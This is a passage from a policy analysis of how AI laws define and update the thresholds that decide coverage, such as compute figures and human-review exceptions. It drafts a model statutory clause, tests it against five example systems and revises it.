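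| Proposal for a federal definition | The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Regular updates | Depends on consultation with the companies it would cover |

A delegated act is a rule that the European Commission adopts under a power in the statute and that Parliament or the Council can block. The Commission can use one to raise or lower the compute threshold or to amend the criteria in Annex XIII, and it also mentions adding further thresholds. Article 51 lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, so the Commission would not have to argue that they are relevant.

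A new law could easily include both a timetable for reviewing its triggers and a power to update them. California has only the timetable, and the EU has only the power for its compute threshold.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct CAISI, a technical body in the Commerce Department, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. A single national definition would stop state laws from diverging. Congress would still have to decide whether CAISI's definition binds companies as soon as it is published or only after formal rulemaking with public comment. Without the rulemaking requirement, CAISI could subject a company to heavy duties by revising a document.

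A threshold that can be updated makes the law less certain. Developers plan large training runs months ahead, and a change in the threshold can alter their duties after they have spent the money. Notice periods help, but they can be too long. The EU gave models already on the market in August 2025 two years to comply, by which time many will be obsolete. A legislature can also limit how far the regulator may move a threshold. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, a regulator that keeps covering the same level of ability will reach a tenfold limit in about 15 months and a hundredfold limit in about two and a half years.

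Regulatory capture is a risk because companies know the most about their own models. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers' own criteria still partly determine what "frontier" means, and that providers don't have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that makes these choices visible without dictating them. The same idea would work for updates. A regulator could publish every proposal it received for a new threshold, with a list of the models each would add or remove, so that anyone could see whose products a change would exempt.

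Neglect of the threshold may be the bigger danger. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began. If 165 models exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, the central forecast mentioned earlier, a unit of that size would have between four and five models per person to follow, in addition to any work on reconsidering the threshold. Expert advice also takes time. The Commission's research service, the JRC (2025), ran a worldwide pool of experts from September 2024 to June 2025 to work out how to classify models.

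A fixed review date is the simplest protection against neglect. The regulator should have to publish a decision every year, with reasons, even if it decides to change nothing. Annual review also helps with the dilemma described in the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and others, that acting too early can lock in bad rules and waiting can leave people exposed. A legislature that expects to be wrong can start with a rough number if it has arranged for someone to check that number against the evidence and correct it.

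### A worked clause

A drafter in a hurry would borrow from existing laws. The draft below takes its numerical threshold from California, its focus on released models from the EU, and its exception for human review from European privacy law. It also includes short versions of the anti-avoidance wording.

> 1\. This Act applies to anyone who
> (a) uses software to decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or a public benefit, unless a person reviews each decision;
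> (b) releases a model trained with more than 10^26 operations; or
> (c) offers the public a chatbot that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user.
>
> 2\. Persons under common control count as one person. Nominal review does not count as review. A model derived from a covered model is covered.

The five test cases are a spreadsheet that ranks applicants for a benefit, with no human check; a hiring tool whose scores a recruiter signs off in 30 seconds each; a leading model trained from scratch with 8 × 10^25 operations; a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations that only its developer's researchers use; and a companion chatbot that tells users it loves them.

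The draft gets two of them right. It covers the spreadsheet because paragraph (a) refers to software and doesn't require the program to infer anything. It covers the companion because of the relationship, regardless of what the company trains the companion to say about its feelings.

It is unclear whether the draft covers the hiring scorer. Thirty seconds may be too short to read an application, but the employer will argue that its recruiters are experienced, and an inspector would have to examine each employer's records separately. The draft does not cover the other two models, one because its developer trained it efficiently and the other because nobody released it.

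The revision covers systems with or without human review, lowers the compute figure, no longer requires that a system be released, and adds a second test and a power to update the clause.

> 1\. This Act applies to anyone who:
> (a) uses software to score, rank or recommend people for a job, a loan, a home or a public benefit, if the output can change who gets it;
> (b) trains a model with more than 10^25 operations, whether or not they release it; or
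> (c) offers the public a chatbot that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user.
>
> 2\. Anyone who trains a model covered by 1(b), or develops a model derived from one, must notify the Agency of that model. The safety duties apply to each of these models unless its developer shows that it scores below the Agency's published mark.
>
> 3\. The Agency may apply the safety duties to any other model that it shows scores above the mark.
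>
> 4\. Each year the Agency must review the mark and the figure in 1(b) and publish its reasons for changing or keeping them. It may set the figure anywhere from 10^24 to 10^26.

The provisions on affiliates and derived models stay as they were. The provision on nominal review moves to the duties, where it helps to decide whether a rejected applicant's case was properly reconsidered.

| System | First draft | Revised clause |
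|---|---|---|
| Benefits spreadsheet | Covered | Covered |
| Hiring scorer with sign-off | Disputed | Covered |
| Leading model, 8 × 10^25 operations | Missed | Covered |
| Unreleased internal model | Missed | Covered |
| Companion chatbot | Covered | Covered |

The revised clause has new faults. Paragraph (a) now covers an employer that adds up three interviewers' marks in a spreadsheet and hires the person with the highest total. Exempting arithmetic on marks that people gave would fix this, but it would also let an employer hide a bias in how it weights those marks. Covering such employers but imposing very light duties on them is probably better. Paragraph (a) also fails to cover a tool that only summarises applications, a gap that Colorado's new law has too.

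Under paragraph (b), a startup with a $3.5 million model has to notify the Agency and have the model tested. The developer of a weather model trained with enough compute would have to do the same, because the clause omits the word "general" by design, but the model's low score should release it from the safety duties. Paragraph (c) is still too broad, as it was in the first draft, because a general assistant with a good memory can probably sustain a relationship too.

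The worst remaining gap is a dangerous model trained with, say, 5 × 10^24 operations by a company that has never made a larger one. If the company distilled it from someone else's covered model, it must notify the Agency, but it may fail to do so and the Agency may never find out. If the company trained the model independently, the Agency has to find and test it before any safety duty applies. If the company publishes the parameters before the Agency designates the model, they can't be recalled.

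The lower figure will not stay adequate for long either. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, then after about 14 months a developer could use fewer than 10^25 operations to match the model that took 8 × 10^25. The Agency would have to lower the figure at the first annual review, and by the third it would need to ask the legislature for authority to lower it further.
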